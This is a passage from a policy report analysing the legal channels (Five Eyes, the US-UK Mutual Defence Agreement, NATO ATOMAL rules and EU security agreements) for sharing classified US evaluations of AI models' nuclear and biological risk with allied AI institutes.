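5. They obtain consent from every originator. Intelligence agencies should generally answer routine requests within seven working days and must justify refusals in writing. The requester can suggest different wording, and the Director of National Intelligence settles disputes that the agencies can't. The more agencies and governments contribute to a finding, the more likely it is that one will refuse. The developer may also have to agree if the finding includes its confidential information.

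6. An official sends the finding through a government-to-government channel, to someone the foreign government has named in writing. Scientists who know each other well can't simply email the result or discuss it at a conference. At a meeting with several countries, American officials can share military secrets only up to the lowest level that all the countries present may receive. A single participant with limited access can therefore lower the level for everyone.

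The White House's order has an emergency exception that lets an agency head give secrets to people who would not normally qualify, in order to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Officials must disclose as little as possible and report the disclosure to the originator of the information. The exception might help if an attack using an AI model seemed close, but not with routine testing. It would probably not allow officials to share Restricted Data either, because the order can't override the Atomic Energy Act.

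### One finding with four parts

Suppose NNSA tests an unreleased American model and writes a Secret report. The report includes the model's score, 31 out of 40, and a verdict that the model gives more help than earlier models and needs stronger safeguards. It also reproduces one test question, which contains a detail of weapon design. According to an attached intelligence assessment, a hostile group has tried to use AI models to help it obtain a nuclear weapon. NNSA wants to send all this to the AI institute of an ally that has a general security agreement covering Secret information, but no agreement to cooperate on nuclear weapons.

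The verdict is the easiest part to share. A classifier would have to confirm that the verdict reveals nothing about weapon design, and could then treat it as national security information or even as unclassified. NNSA could approve its release to cleared staff at the institute. The developer might still object, because the verdict would reveal an unannounced product.

The total score of 31 out of 40 could probably go to the institute's cleared evaluators, because it reveals little about the right answers without the questions. A breakdown by topic could show which parts of weapon design the model understood, and a classification officer might decide that the breakdown was Restricted Data.

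The test question can't go to anyone in that country, whatever their clearance, because its government has no agreement with the US that allows the transfer. NNSA would have to remove the question before sending the rest.

Because the assessment of the group concerns a nuclear weapons effort, it would be Restricted Data unless the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence had moved it to the category for foreign nuclear information. If they had, intelligence officials could presumably apply the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*. These criteria bar the release of another government's intelligence without its consent and generally require the Director's approval to identify a source.

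The criteria also generally require that approval before an agency gives a country intelligence about itself. If the group were operating on the ally's territory, the ally would most need the assessment, but releasing it might require a decision at a higher level.

| Part of the finding | Likely category | Who must approve release | Possible readers in the allied government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Unclassified or national security information | NNSA, and perhaps the developer | Cleared AI institute staff, or more people if unclassified |
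| Score | National security information | NNSA, and perhaps the developer | Cleared evaluators who need it |
| Test question | Restricted Data | Nobody can approve it without an agreement for cooperation | None |
| Intelligence assessment | Foreign nuclear information, if officials have moved it there | The intelligence agency that wrote it, any government that contributed, and sometimes the Director of National Intelligence | Cleared intelligence officers |

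The allied intelligence service could not automatically pass the assessment to its own country's AI institute. The institute's staff would need the right clearances and a need to know, and the United States would have to approve any use beyond the original purpose. As a result, the institute might know only that the model had scored 31, and the intelligence service only that a particular group was trying to use such models.

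If the ally were the United Kingdom, which has a nuclear weapons agreement with the United States, some people there might be allowed to read the test question. The Energy and Defense Departments would still have to decide that testing a commercial model is a purpose the agreement and the Act allow.

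## Can Five Eyes channels carry these findings to allied AI institutes?

Five Eyes channels can carry some American findings to allied governments, but none of the main agreements provides for delivering them to an AI institute. The partnership's founding agreement covers intercepted communications, not tests of AI models. Nuclear secrets move under separate agreements between defence authorities, of which Britain's is the broadest. Biological findings are legally easier to share, and several defence and intelligence links could carry them. An official in the receiving country would still have to pass any finding to a civilian institute, usually with American permission.

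### What the intelligence agreement covers

Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of Second World War codebreaking. The American and British signals intelligence boards signed its founding agreement, now called UKUSA, on 5 March 1946. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* describes the signing as a reaffirmation of their wartime cooperation. The other three countries joined later.

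The partners agreed to exchange what they learned from collecting foreign communications, studying their traffic patterns, breaking codes and translating messages. According to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*, each side was to hand over all its communications intelligence "without request and as a matter of routine".

UKUSA's promise to share intelligence from intercepted communications does not cover NNSA's test results, which come from asking a model about nuclear weapons. It would cover an intercept showing that a terrorist group was using a particular model and where the group had got stuck. UKUSA is therefore a better route for sharing the threat intelligence behind a test than the test questions or the score.

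Even intercepts do not circulate freely inside each government. NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946) set common rules for the two signals intelligence boards and other officials to apply when protecting and distributing them. An AI institute would have to qualify as a recipient under whatever rules have since replaced these.

Among American agencies, the NSA has the closest ties to Five Eyes signals agencies, but other agencies lead the nuclear and biological tests and therefore hold most of the findings that allies would want.

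Ministers, cyber agencies and defence scientists from the same countries also meet regularly. People often call these meetings Five Eyes too, but they have their own terms. The table compares UKUSA with the other arrangements that might fit an AI finding.

| Arrangement | Members | Subject | Main limit for AI findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKUSA agreement, 1946 | All five | Communications intelligence | Covers intercepts, not tests |
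| Mutual Defence Agreement, 1958 | US and UK | Nuclear weapons, nuclear threat reduction and naval reactors | Restricts how the recipient may use the information |
| Atomic defence agreement, 1959 | US and Canada | Nuclear defence planning and military reactors | Allows use only for defence plans |
| Memorandum on chemical, biological and radiological defence | US, UK, Canada and Australia | Protection against these weapons | Concerns military defence, and leaves out New Zealand |
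| The Technical Cooperation Program | All five | Defence science and technology | American policy on military secrets still applies |
| Project arrangement on countering weapons of mass destruction | US and UK | Developing, testing and buying new defences | Serves defence projects |

### Britain's nuclear agreement

The Mutual Defence Agreement is the most comprehensive nuclear agreement the United States has with any country, according to the US Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). Its current text, available in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes*, lets the US and UK governments exchange nuclear secrets that they jointly consider necessary for purposes such as evaluating potential enemies' capabilities in using nuclear weapons. This wording matches section 144(b) of the Atomic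 Energy Act, the most promising legal basis for sharing an AI test. The other purposes are defence plans, training, compatible delivery systems and military reactors. A separate clause covers information that would improve the recipient's own weapons.

In July 2024 the two governments agreed to add a sentence on threat reduction. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024) records their understanding that the listed purposes include "support of nuclear threat reduction capabilities". The amendment took effect on 14 November 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024).

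The Energy Department describes threat reduction as keeping nuclear materials from non-state actors and countering terrorism that involves weapons of mass destruction. Testing whether a model would help terrorists get a nuclear weapon fits that description well. The fit is weaker for tests of whether it would speed up a government's weapons programme, although the agreement's preamble describes the spread of weapons technology to states as a danger.

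However, the new sentence may add little. It begins "For the avoidance of doubt", a phrase lawyers use to clarify what a text already means. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* told Parliament that the changes to this article reflected updated terminology and classification language. Joe Pitt-Rashid, a defence official, told members of the House of Lords that many of the amendments were "more about housekeeping" than a change of intent, according to a UK Parliament transcript. But he said the governments had also included provisions that might help in future. Such provisions could help with AI testing, even if nobody had it in mind.

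The amendment also can't add to the purposes that the Atomic Energy Act allows. American lawyers who favoured a transfer could still point out that Congress had a chance to block the amendment but let it take effect.

Even if lawyers let NNSA send Britain a test question with its reference answer, the agreement would limit how British officials could use it. Unless another provision specifically authorises a different use, they may use it only to prepare or carry out defence plans, which include evaluating enemy capabilities. A defence analyst could use the answer to judge how much a model would help a hostile state. UK AISI would also want to use it to press a developer for better safeguards, which is harder to call a defence plan. The sentence on threat reduction could be read to authorise this use, but the agreement does not settle the point.

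The United States can also specify which categories of people may see the information. American officials could give UK AISI access by approving a few of its cleared evaluators by role. If they instead approved only weapons scientists and defence intelligence staff, British officials could not add the institute on their own authority.

Britain can't pass the information to another country unless the United States authorises it or tells Britain that it has already given that country the same information. If the United States sent a finding to both Britain and Canada, their officials could therefore discuss it without further authorisation only if it had told each government that the other had the finding.

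The amendment may be more useful for unclassified material, because it added "Controlled Unclassified Information" to what the governments can exchange. NNSA's controlled but unclassified list of warning signs for nuclear conversations might qualify, and it would help UK AISI check whether a company's filter caught the right conversations. The Mutual Defence Agreement does not prevent the governments from sharing such information by other routes, so sharing it may not require a nuclear treaty.

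Unlike the other three countries, Britain also has its own nuclear weapons scientists, who could mark a model's answers without seeing NNSA's reference answers and give UK AISI a verdict. But some of their knowledge came from the United States under the agreement, and its use would still be restricted. British officials would have to be sure that a verdict did not depend on that knowledge, or ask the United States for permission.

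### Nuclear agreements with the other three

Canada's agreement, *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (Government of Canada, 1959), includes the same purpose of evaluating potential enemies, so Canadian defence officials can make much the same case for receiving a test result. But the agreement has no clause on improving weapon design and no sentence on threat reduction.

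It also requires the recipient to use the information "exclusively" for preparing or carrying out defence plans. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense purposes* (1959) shows that Britain's agreement began with the same restriction. Later changes made that agreement more flexible. Evaluating an enemy probably counts as defence planning, since the Canadian agreement lists it as a reason to share information, though the text does not expressly say so. A civilian institute's advice to an AI company almost certainly does not count.

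Australia signed an agreement with the United States on atomic information for defence in 1957, the year before Congress widened what such agreements could cover. If the 1957 agreement is still in force, it might support a narrow exchange about an enemy's weapons. Australia's newer agreement with the United States and Britain, made for the AUKUS submarine programme, is about naval reactors and would help little with questions about weapon design.

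New Zealand, which has banned nuclear weapons from its territory since 1987, does not appear to have a comparable agreement. Without one, American officials can't send it Restricted Data for defence purposes, however close its intelligence ties are.

These limits apply only to Restricted Data. NNSA could still use the ordinary disclosure rules to send any of the four governments a verdict that contains none.

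### Biological defence and defence science

Sharing biological findings does not require an agreement under the Atomic Energy Act. The four-nation memorandum on chemical, biological and radiological defence exists to protect people against such weapons, so it seems better suited to sharing findings for use in defence than for use in decisions about whether a company should release a model. Its members collaborate on research, equipment, military doctrine, operations and training, and set up international task forces on particular problems. A finding that AI made a certain kind of attack more likely could affect which vaccines or detectors they should develop.

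Britain and the United States recently added a ten-year arrangement on countering weapons of mass destruction. It covers joint research, development, testing and purchases of new defences, according to CPE CBRND, the US Army's office for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence equipment. The two countries can start projects faster because they no longer need a new agreement for each one. A joint tool for detecting dangerous biological requests to AI models might qualify as a new defence, which would give the partners a reason to share the test results behind it. A finding unconnected to any project would fit the arrangement less well.

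The Technical Cooperation Program has a broader subject and includes New Zealand. Defence scientists from all five countries use it to exchange information, coordinate programmes and do joint research. The US Department of Defense's *DoDI 3100.08* (2012) allows classified exchanges on basic defence technology and generic military systems if they are clearly in the American interest. These exchanges must also comply with the National Disclosure Policy, so members still need the normal approvals.

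Methods for testing AI could plausibly count as defence technology, and this channel may be the best place for defence scientists to discuss them. It is harder to count the results as defence technology, because a commercial chatbot's score on biological questions would not become military information just because defence scientists were interested in it.

Each country takes part in the programme through its defence department or armed forces, so the scientists who receive a finding may work for a different minister from the people who test AI models.

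### From a government to its AI institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Defence Secretary is responsible for the Mutual Defence Agreement, and GCHQ represents Britain in the UKUSA signals intelligence agreement. An American nuclear finding would therefore probably go to the Ministry of Defence, and an intercept would go to GCHQ, before UK AISI could ask for it.

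The institute has links to these bodies. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, and draw on expertise from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The laboratory is the more useful link for a biological finding, because its scientists could tell the institute which results were worrying even if they could not show it the American report.

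Canada's AI Safety Institute is part of the federal industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The obvious intermediary would be the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, for intelligence, and the Department of National Defence for nuclear or military information. Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The corresponding intermediaries there would be the Australian Signals Directorate and the defence department. For both countries, these intermediaries are inferred from the agencies' roles in the Five Eyes partnership.

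New Zealand seems to have no equivalent AI institute. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the other four Five Eyes countries as members of the international network of AI institutes, but not New Zealand. An American finding would probably go no further than New Zealand's signals agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau, or its defence force.

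The British and Canadian nuclear agreements do not mention AI institutes but do not exclude them, because each is between governments and lets the originator of the information decide who may read it.

Intelligence that a government can't share with its AI institute can affect what the institute tests. Suppose the NSA tells GCHQ that a hostile group has been using a certain open-weight model to plan a biological attack. GCHQ can watch the group, but under originator control it may need American consent to tell UK AISI. Without that consent, the people best able to examine the model would not know about the warning and might spend the next few weeks testing a different one.

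### What the five governments have said about AI

Home affairs and security ministers from the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026. In the AI and national security section of their statement, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), they committed to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models" to support secure innovation and strengthen cybersecurity. They also discussed which model characteristics might call for extra government scrutiny, and shared lessons from each country's exercises in responding to an AI crisis.

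The statement does not mention AI institutes, classified evaluations, nuclear or biological weapons, or the sharing of test results. A discussion of which models need scrutiny could well draw on test results, but the ministers did not promise to exchange them. The UK government's *Five Country Ministerial 2024 Communique* (2024) already had a section on AI's national security risks, so the subject was not new to the group.

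The five countries' cyber agencies issued a joint statement on AI on 22 June 2026. *Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued statement on cyber risks* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) lists the Australian, Canadian and New Zealand signals agencies among the signatories. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the statement as a call to action for organisations facing AI threats. Both accounts describe public advice about cyberattacks and mention no exchange of model test results. The statement does show that the signals agencies can agree a common position on AI, which would be hard without sharing some of their assessments.

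On 13 October, Britain and Canada came closer to publicly describing a channel for findings. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they recommitted their two AI institutes to working together and promised better information-sharing on AI security, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting".

"Sensitive" in the announcement does not necessarily mean classified, and the governments did not say that the institutes themselves would send or receive the reports. A British intelligence agency might send a report to its Canadian counterpart, which would then decide whether to tell the Canadian institute. The United States was not a party to the announcement, so the announcement does not commit American agencies to anything. British officials could use the channel for UK AISI's own findings, but they would need permission to include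 classified American information.

### Is the partnership a ready channel?

The case for using Five Eyes channels is largely practical, because the five governments already have cleared staff, secure links and decades of experience protecting each other's secrets. American intelligence agencies have a standard marking, FVEY, for documents that can be released to all five countries. Models change every few months, and building a separate secure system for AI institutes would take years.

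Some people close to UK AISI think it already benefits from Five Eyes. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, called its partnership with the US government "very robust" in an article published by CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. The article attributes this strength to Britain's place in Five Eyes. It also reports that when Anthropic first held back its Mythos model from release, UK AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to evaluate the model's safety. But Bradley's remark concerns the relationship in general, and access to a company's model does not show that American agencies share their classified results.

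Sceptics can point out that, in Five Eyes channels, signals agencies normally deal with signals agencies, and defence scientists with defence scientists. CAISI, UK AISI's American counterpart, is neither a signals agency nor a defence science body. To reach UK AISI through Five Eyes, an NNSA finding would have to go from the nuclear agency to an American security organisation, then to a British one, and then to civilians at UK AISI. Officials at each stage would need a reason to pass it on, and few of them have AI testing as their main job.

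A dispute in September 2026 gave the sceptics more evidence. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic had not given the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. A senior administration official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and gave as one reason "Because they're American companies".

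This came less than a month after the Sydney ministers promised to work on timely access. It also concerned model access, which is much easier to share than classified information because a company can let UK AISI test a model without any security agreement. If Five Eyes membership did not protect that access, it is unlikely to guarantee access to classified results.

The administration soon reversed the request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. The dispute is weak evidence that the intelligence agencies that run the Five Eyes relationship distrust UK AISI, because they do not seem to have started it and it was also about who should test a model first. It more strongly suggests that the institute's access depends on White House decisions, which can change within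 weeks.

The Five Eyes partners could probably share a warning quickly if senior officials wanted to. But nobody has produced a public example of a classified American nuclear or biological evaluation reaching an allied AI institute through Five Eyes channels, and the agreements give the institutes no right to ask for such evaluations.

### Verdicts by country

These verdicts cover classified American findings and assume the agency that produced the findings is willing to share them. A "nuclear" finding here is one that contains Restricted Data.

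| Country | Nuclear finding: government | Nuclear finding: AI institute | Biological finding: government | Biological finding: AI institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Probably, if it concerns terrorists or a hostile state | Possible for approved staff, but unproven | Yes | Plausible with American consent |
| Canada | Possible for defence planning | Unlikely | Yes | Possible, but less well supported than for Britain |
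| Australia | Doubtful, except perhaps for a narrow defence purpose | Very unlikely | Yes | Possible, with little public evidence |
| New Zealand | No apparent route | No known institute | Yes, through intelligence or defence science | No known institute |

Whether Britain can receive the nuclear findings depends mostly on why it wants them. A Ministry of Defence request about one hostile group would have a good chance of approval, and the ministry might then get permission to brief a few people at UK AISI. If the institute asked for NNSA's questions so that it could test every new model, the request would probably fail, even if all its evaluators had clearances.

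Britain is in a stronger position on biology. UK AISI already has results that American agencies may want, and it has a link to defence scientists who can interpret a secret report. The remaining obstacle is consent, which American officials can give without amending a treaty or finding a purpose that the Atomic Energy Act permits.

The October announcement makes it more likely that Canada and Britain will exchange biological findings, but it does little to help Canada receive American ones. The Canadian institute probably has the best chance of seeing an American finding if American officials clear a report for all five countries and Canada's signals agency then agrees to show it to the institute. Nuclear findings are less likely to reach the institute, because the 1959 agreement restricts the information to defence plans and the institute belongs to an industry ministry.

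Australia is in a similar position on biology, through the four-nation memorandum and its intelligence links, but it has made no public statement like Canada's connecting its institute to Five Eyes reporting. Its submarine agreement may leave it with more people cleared for nuclear secrets, but they could not use that access to obtain weapon-design questions for the AI institute.

New Zealand takes part in the political discussions. The New Zealand National Party's *Five Country Ministers meet on security challenges* (2026) announced that Mark Mitchell, the associate minister for national security and intelligence, would represent the country in Sydney. New Zealand's officials could receive a biological warning, or a nuclear verdict that contains no Restricted Data, but they would have to find their own experts to test the model or ask one of the other four countries to test it.

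## Can NATO or European Union channels carry them?

Allies outside the Five Eyes, such as Germany and France, need another way to receive American findings. NATO's rules would let Washington send a classified biological finding to every member at once, and a separate NATO agreement covers classified nuclear information, marked ATOMAL. But that agreement reserves nuclear information for people working on NATO missions, which rules out nearly everyone at a civilian AI institute. The European Union can receive American classified information other than nuclear weapons data. Its AI Office, which regulates the most capable models, could in principle receive this information too, but it would struggle to act against a company on evidence it could not disclose.

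### How NATO protects information

NATO's current rules are in the *Agreement Between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for the Security of Information*, which members signed in Brussels in March 1997. The rules cover information that NATO produces, that a member submits to NATO, or that one member gives another in support of a NATO programme, project or contract. Members must keep the original classification, use the information only for the purposes of the Treaty and decisions made under it, and get the originator's consent before disclosing it outside NATO. Each country must also have a national security authority to apply the rules at home. In the United States this is the Secretary of Defense.

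NATO membership alone therefore does not cover every exchange of secrets between allies. Suppose CAISI wanted to send a Dutch ministry a secret test result to help it decide whether a commercial model was safe. The 1997 agreement would protect the result only if the transfer supported a NATO project. Otherwise, the United States and the Netherlands would need a bilateral agreement, which the 1997 text allows.

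The US Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing*, a sample text for officials about to receive NATO classified information, defines four classification levels. The table lists them beside the American and EU levels.

| NATO level | Effect of a leak on NATO | American level | EU level |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSMIC TOP SECRET | Exceptionally grave damage | TOP SECRET | TRES SECRET UE |
| NATO SECRET | Serious damage | SECRET | SECRET UE |
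| NATO CONFIDENTIAL | Damage | CONFIDENTIAL | CONFIDENTIEL UE |
| NATO RESTRICTED | Disadvantage | None | RESTREINT UE |

The 1997 agreement requires clearances only for information marked NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above, so institute staff without them might be able to read a finding marked NATO RESTRICTED if their country's rules allowed it.

The originator of a secret has less control over it inside NATO than in a bilateral exchange, where the recipient must ask before telling a third country. Once the United States has released a secret to NATO, whoever holds it decides who else within NATO may see it, unless the Americans set restrictions at release. An agency that wants only biological defence specialists to read a finding must therefore say so when it releases the finding. The originator can still veto release outside NATO, through a NATO committee.

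The 1997 agreement does not exclude civilian bodies, so an AI institute in a NATO country could qualify to receive a biological finding. Its staff would need clearances and an official reason to read the document. For anything at NATO SECRET or above, the institute would also need access to its country's registry system, which tracks who holds each document.

The limit on use is the harder condition to meet. An institute could read a biological finding to advise its defence ministry. As under Britain's nuclear agreement, using the finding to put pressure on an AI developer would be harder to justify, and a cautious official would ask the United States first.

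### ATOMAL

Nuclear secrets fall under a separate agreement, signed in Paris on 18 June 1964. NATO's *Agreement Between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Co-operation* covers information the United States has designated as Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, and other members can contribute their own atomic information. According to the US Department of Defense, the ATOMAL marking also covers British atomic information released to NATO. British weapons scientists could therefore give NATO their own judgement of a model, within the limits on their use of American secrets.

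The United States shares information it considers necessary for the purposes in section 144(b) of the Atomic Energy Act, including the evaluation of potential enemies' capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for NATO's defence plans and activities and for developing delivery systems.

A technical annex lists the types of information that the United States may supply. The main text refers to "potential enemies", which could include a terrorist group, but the relevant entry in the annex refers to "potential enemy nations". A finding that a model would speed up a hostile state's weapons programme might fit that entry, but a finding about terrorists would not.

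Most of the other entries concern weapons that the United States might make available to NATO, the effects of nuclear explosions, and protection against them. None covers how to design a weapon from scratch, which is the subject of the most sensitive test questions. A final entry lets the United States share other information that its authorities consider necessary to support NATO, if the Act permits the transfer. The United States could share an AI finding under this entry, but only if it had already decided that NATO needed it.

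An old classification handbook from Allied Command Europe, then one of NATO's main military commands, describes the American contribution as coming from Formerly Restricted Data, which mostly concerns the military use of weapons. This suggests that the system did not normally carry design secrets.

Under a second annex, nobody may read atomic information "solely by virtue of rank, appointment, or security clearance". A reader must be a national of a NATO country, hold a clearance that covers atomic information, and have duties that require it. If the United States has given the information to a member state, those duties must help that state meet its commitments to NATO. The United States can also limit access to particular categories of people.

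A government must also carry out a background investigation before civilians outside its defence establishment can read atomic information classified Secret. That would apply to most AI institute staff. In the United States, Defense Department employees need a clearance and briefing for Restricted Data, while officials in most other departments need a "Q" clearance from the Energy Department. CAISI's evaluators would need a "Q" clearance to read an ATOMAL document.

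An evaluator from an allied institute could probably qualify only by doing a NATO job. For example, a defence ministry might borrow an evaluator to help NATO planners judge whether AI was speeding up an enemy state's weapons programme. That person could read the relevant finding but could not use it back at the institute to test the next commercial model.

The rules for handling the document would also be awkward for people used to software. *Overeenkomst tussen Staten die partij zijn bij het Noordatlantisch Verdrag, tot samenwerking* (2020), published in the Dutch government's treaty series, Tractatenblad, prints both annexes in full. Recipients need American approval to copy or extract from a Secret document, except in an emergency, and typing a test question into an institute's evaluation software would presumably count as copying. Recipients must also report each year every atomic document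 they received and who got it. NATO inspectors visit at least once every twelve months and send their reports to the United States.

The 1964 agreement also gives the United States the right to use any invention or discovery that results from its information for defence, free of charge. An institute that used an American question to develop a better way of testing models might have to hand over the method.

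Verdragenbank's *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for co-operation*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 31 parties, including Finland and Sweden, which joined the agreement in 2024. North Macedonia is a NATO member but is not listed.

The joining date listed for a country in the treaty database does not prove that it can already receive American nuclear secrets. Croatia became a party in January 2011, but President Obama did not send the agreement to Congress for Croatia until September 2013. In his message, printed in the US House of Representatives' *Text of Agreement Between Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Cooperation* (2013), he explained that the United States could not exchange atomic information with the new party until Congress had had its 60 days to review the arrangement.

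### Does NATO test frontier models?

There is no public evidence that any NATO body tests frontier models for nuclear or biological risk, or has a stated role in passing such results to members. NATO does use frontier models, mostly to defend its networks.

OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published in November 2026, announced that the company was working with NATO's Communications and Information Agency to give the alliance's core institutions advanced cybersecurity models. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) in a month, but this heavy use doesn't show whether anyone at NATO has checked what information about pathogens the same models can provide.

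An exercise in Tallinn that month came closer to testing. Participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations (Fox and Lion, *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month*, 2026), with help from OpenAI (Tucker, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, 2026). They were judging whether the agents worked, whereas an evaluation for weapons risk tests what a model could do for an enemy and needs different experts.

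NATO could take on this role, since it already has cleared staff, secure networks and a working relationship with a leading developer. But its members do not have equal access to the models. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that Washington was deciding which allies could use the models with the strongest hacking abilities, and that the argument at the Ankara summit was confined to informal conversations. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, argues that European allies must be able to use advanced models in defence without the United States. If they built that capacity, they would have their own models to test and some findings to offer in return, but they would still lack NNSA's answers on weapon design.

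### The European Union's agreements

The EU signed an agreement on classified information with the United States on 30 April 2007. According to the civil liberties group Statewatch (2012), the agreement became operational that summer, after the EU confirmed in a letter of 26 July that the United States could protect EU secrets. The EU still relied on the agreement in 2024, citing it in a deal with the United States on launching Galileo navigation satellites.

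The EU-US agreement on classified information (European Union, 2007) covers information classified up to Top Secret. It is not an agreement for cooperation under the Atomic Energy Act, so it cannot be used to share Restricted Data. It could be used to share a biological finding, or a conclusion about a model's nuclear risk with the weapons data removed.

As in other security agreements, the recipient needs written approval to use a secret for a new purpose or disclose it further. The EU's internal rules are compatible with this requirement. Under *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015), the originator of classified information sets its classification level and chooses its first recipients. A non-EU country can be an originator, so the United States keeps control over secrets it shares with the European Commission, which may not declassify or downgrade them without its written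 consent.

The delivery route could deter the United States from sharing results with the EU. Classified documents normally go to the chief registry officer of the Council, where member governments meet, and the officer forwards them to the member states and the Commission. A finding meant for a few specialists could reach 27 governments, including those of Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, which are not in NATO. If only specific American officials may see a document, the agreement lets the United States name particular EU recipients and send it through the Commission's security directorate instead.

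EU members can also send the EU information of their own. The Council of the EU's *Agreement between the Member States of the European Union* (2011) protects secrets that they exchange in the EU's interest, including with EU institutions. France, for example, could send the AI Office a French assessment of a model. Britain can do something similar under a separate treaty, published in the UK government's *UK/EU* (2021), so UK AISI could share its own classified findings with the EU. Neither country could include American secrets without permission.

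NATO is a less promising source for the EU. The two organisations have had an information security agreement since March 2003, but Cyprus has no such agreement with NATO, and Türkiye, which does not recognise the Cypriot government, has long resisted exchanges that would include Cyprus. NATO cannot give the EU any ATOMAL information, because the 1964 agreement forbids NATO to send it outside its own jurisdiction, except to member states. If the United States wanted to share a biological finding with the EU, it would do better to send it directly.

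### The AI Office as a recipient

The AI Office is part of the Commission, which the 2007 agreement names as a recipient. Its officials could therefore read classified American information if they had clearances and their duties required it. Each official's clearance depends on an investigation by their home government.

Outside help would be harder to arrange. The EU has used contractors, including SecureBio, for biological evaluations. Before the AI Office could show a contractor classified American information, it would need written American consent and would have to check that the firm and its premises had suitable clearances. If the office relies on outside biologists, it might receive a finding that none of its usual experts are allowed to read.

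The main difficulty is how a regulator can use classified results. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models, require changes, restrict or withdraw the models from the market, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. UK AISI mostly relies on persuasion, so it can raise a concern without proving it, whereas the Commission's decisions have legal force and companies can challenge them in court.

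Suppose the United States told the AI Office that an unreleased model gave serious help with a biological weapon. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond. If the American report were the main evidence, the developer would want to know what testers had asked, how they had marked the answers, and whether they had removed the model's safeguards. The AI Office could not reveal any of this without written American approval.

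The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem in the 2013 case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen over alleged links to terrorism. The judges accepted that an authority might have good reason to keep evidence from the person concerned, in which case it could show the evidence to the court and give the person a summary. If it did not produce the evidence, the court would decide without it. Kadi won because the EU had offered no evidence for the allegations he denied. It had relied on a United Nations committee's account of its reasons, much as the AI Office might rely on an American verdict. A case about AI would differ in many ways, but a regulator that had received only the conclusion that a model was dangerous would be in a weak position.

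The developer might already know about the finding, since most leading developers are American and some of their staff have clearances. The US government could then let the company discuss it with the AI Office. But it would also have to trust the company's lawyers and the EU's judges with the evidence, and it might not want to help a foreign regulator penalise an American company.

The AI Office could more practically use a secret finding as a lead. It could run its own biological test on the suspect model and base any decision on results that it could show the developer. American officials would have to allow this when they shared the finding, because opening an investigation is itself a use of the information. The approach would not work for weapon design, because the AI Office has no reliable way to grade the model's answers.

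EU bodies can also obtain models without a secret channel. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported in September that the agency was testing Mythos 5, after Brussels negotiated for access. Evidence from an EU body's own tests would be much easier to use against a developer than secret evidence from the United States.

### What NATO adds to a bilateral channel

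A NATO release can reach 31 other countries through one system, including allies with limited bilateral arrangements with Washington. They would all receive the same warning at about the same time, which would help if they needed to prepare vaccines or detectors together. ATOMAL gives allies without a broad agreement like Britain's at least a narrow legal route to receive nuclear findings.

The larger audience also increases the risk of a leak. If, for illustration, each of the 31 countries had an independent 1% chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99³¹, or about 27%. Real risks vary between countries, so an official deciding what to release to NATO has to consider the least careful recipient as well as the average one.

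The United States could give NATO less detail than it gives Britain. It might show British evaluators a model's biological test results topic by topic, with the intelligence that explained why one topic mattered, and tell NATO in a single paragraph only that the model had become more dangerous. That paragraph could be enough for a defence ministry planning its medical stockpiles, but an AI institute would need the British version to check the result or test the next model.

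## Which partner institutes do clearance requirements exclude?

Clearance requirements probably prevent most staff at the Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean AI institutes, which sit outside the ministries that normally handle secrets, from seeing classified American findings. France's institute is better placed, because the office that leads it also sets the country's secrecy rules. Kenya's position is unclear. Japan, the best-documented case, introduced a new clearance system in May 2025 but had cleared only 18 people under it by the end of that year, all of them government officials. Staff at Japan's institute would probably have to go through a separate process meant for contractors.
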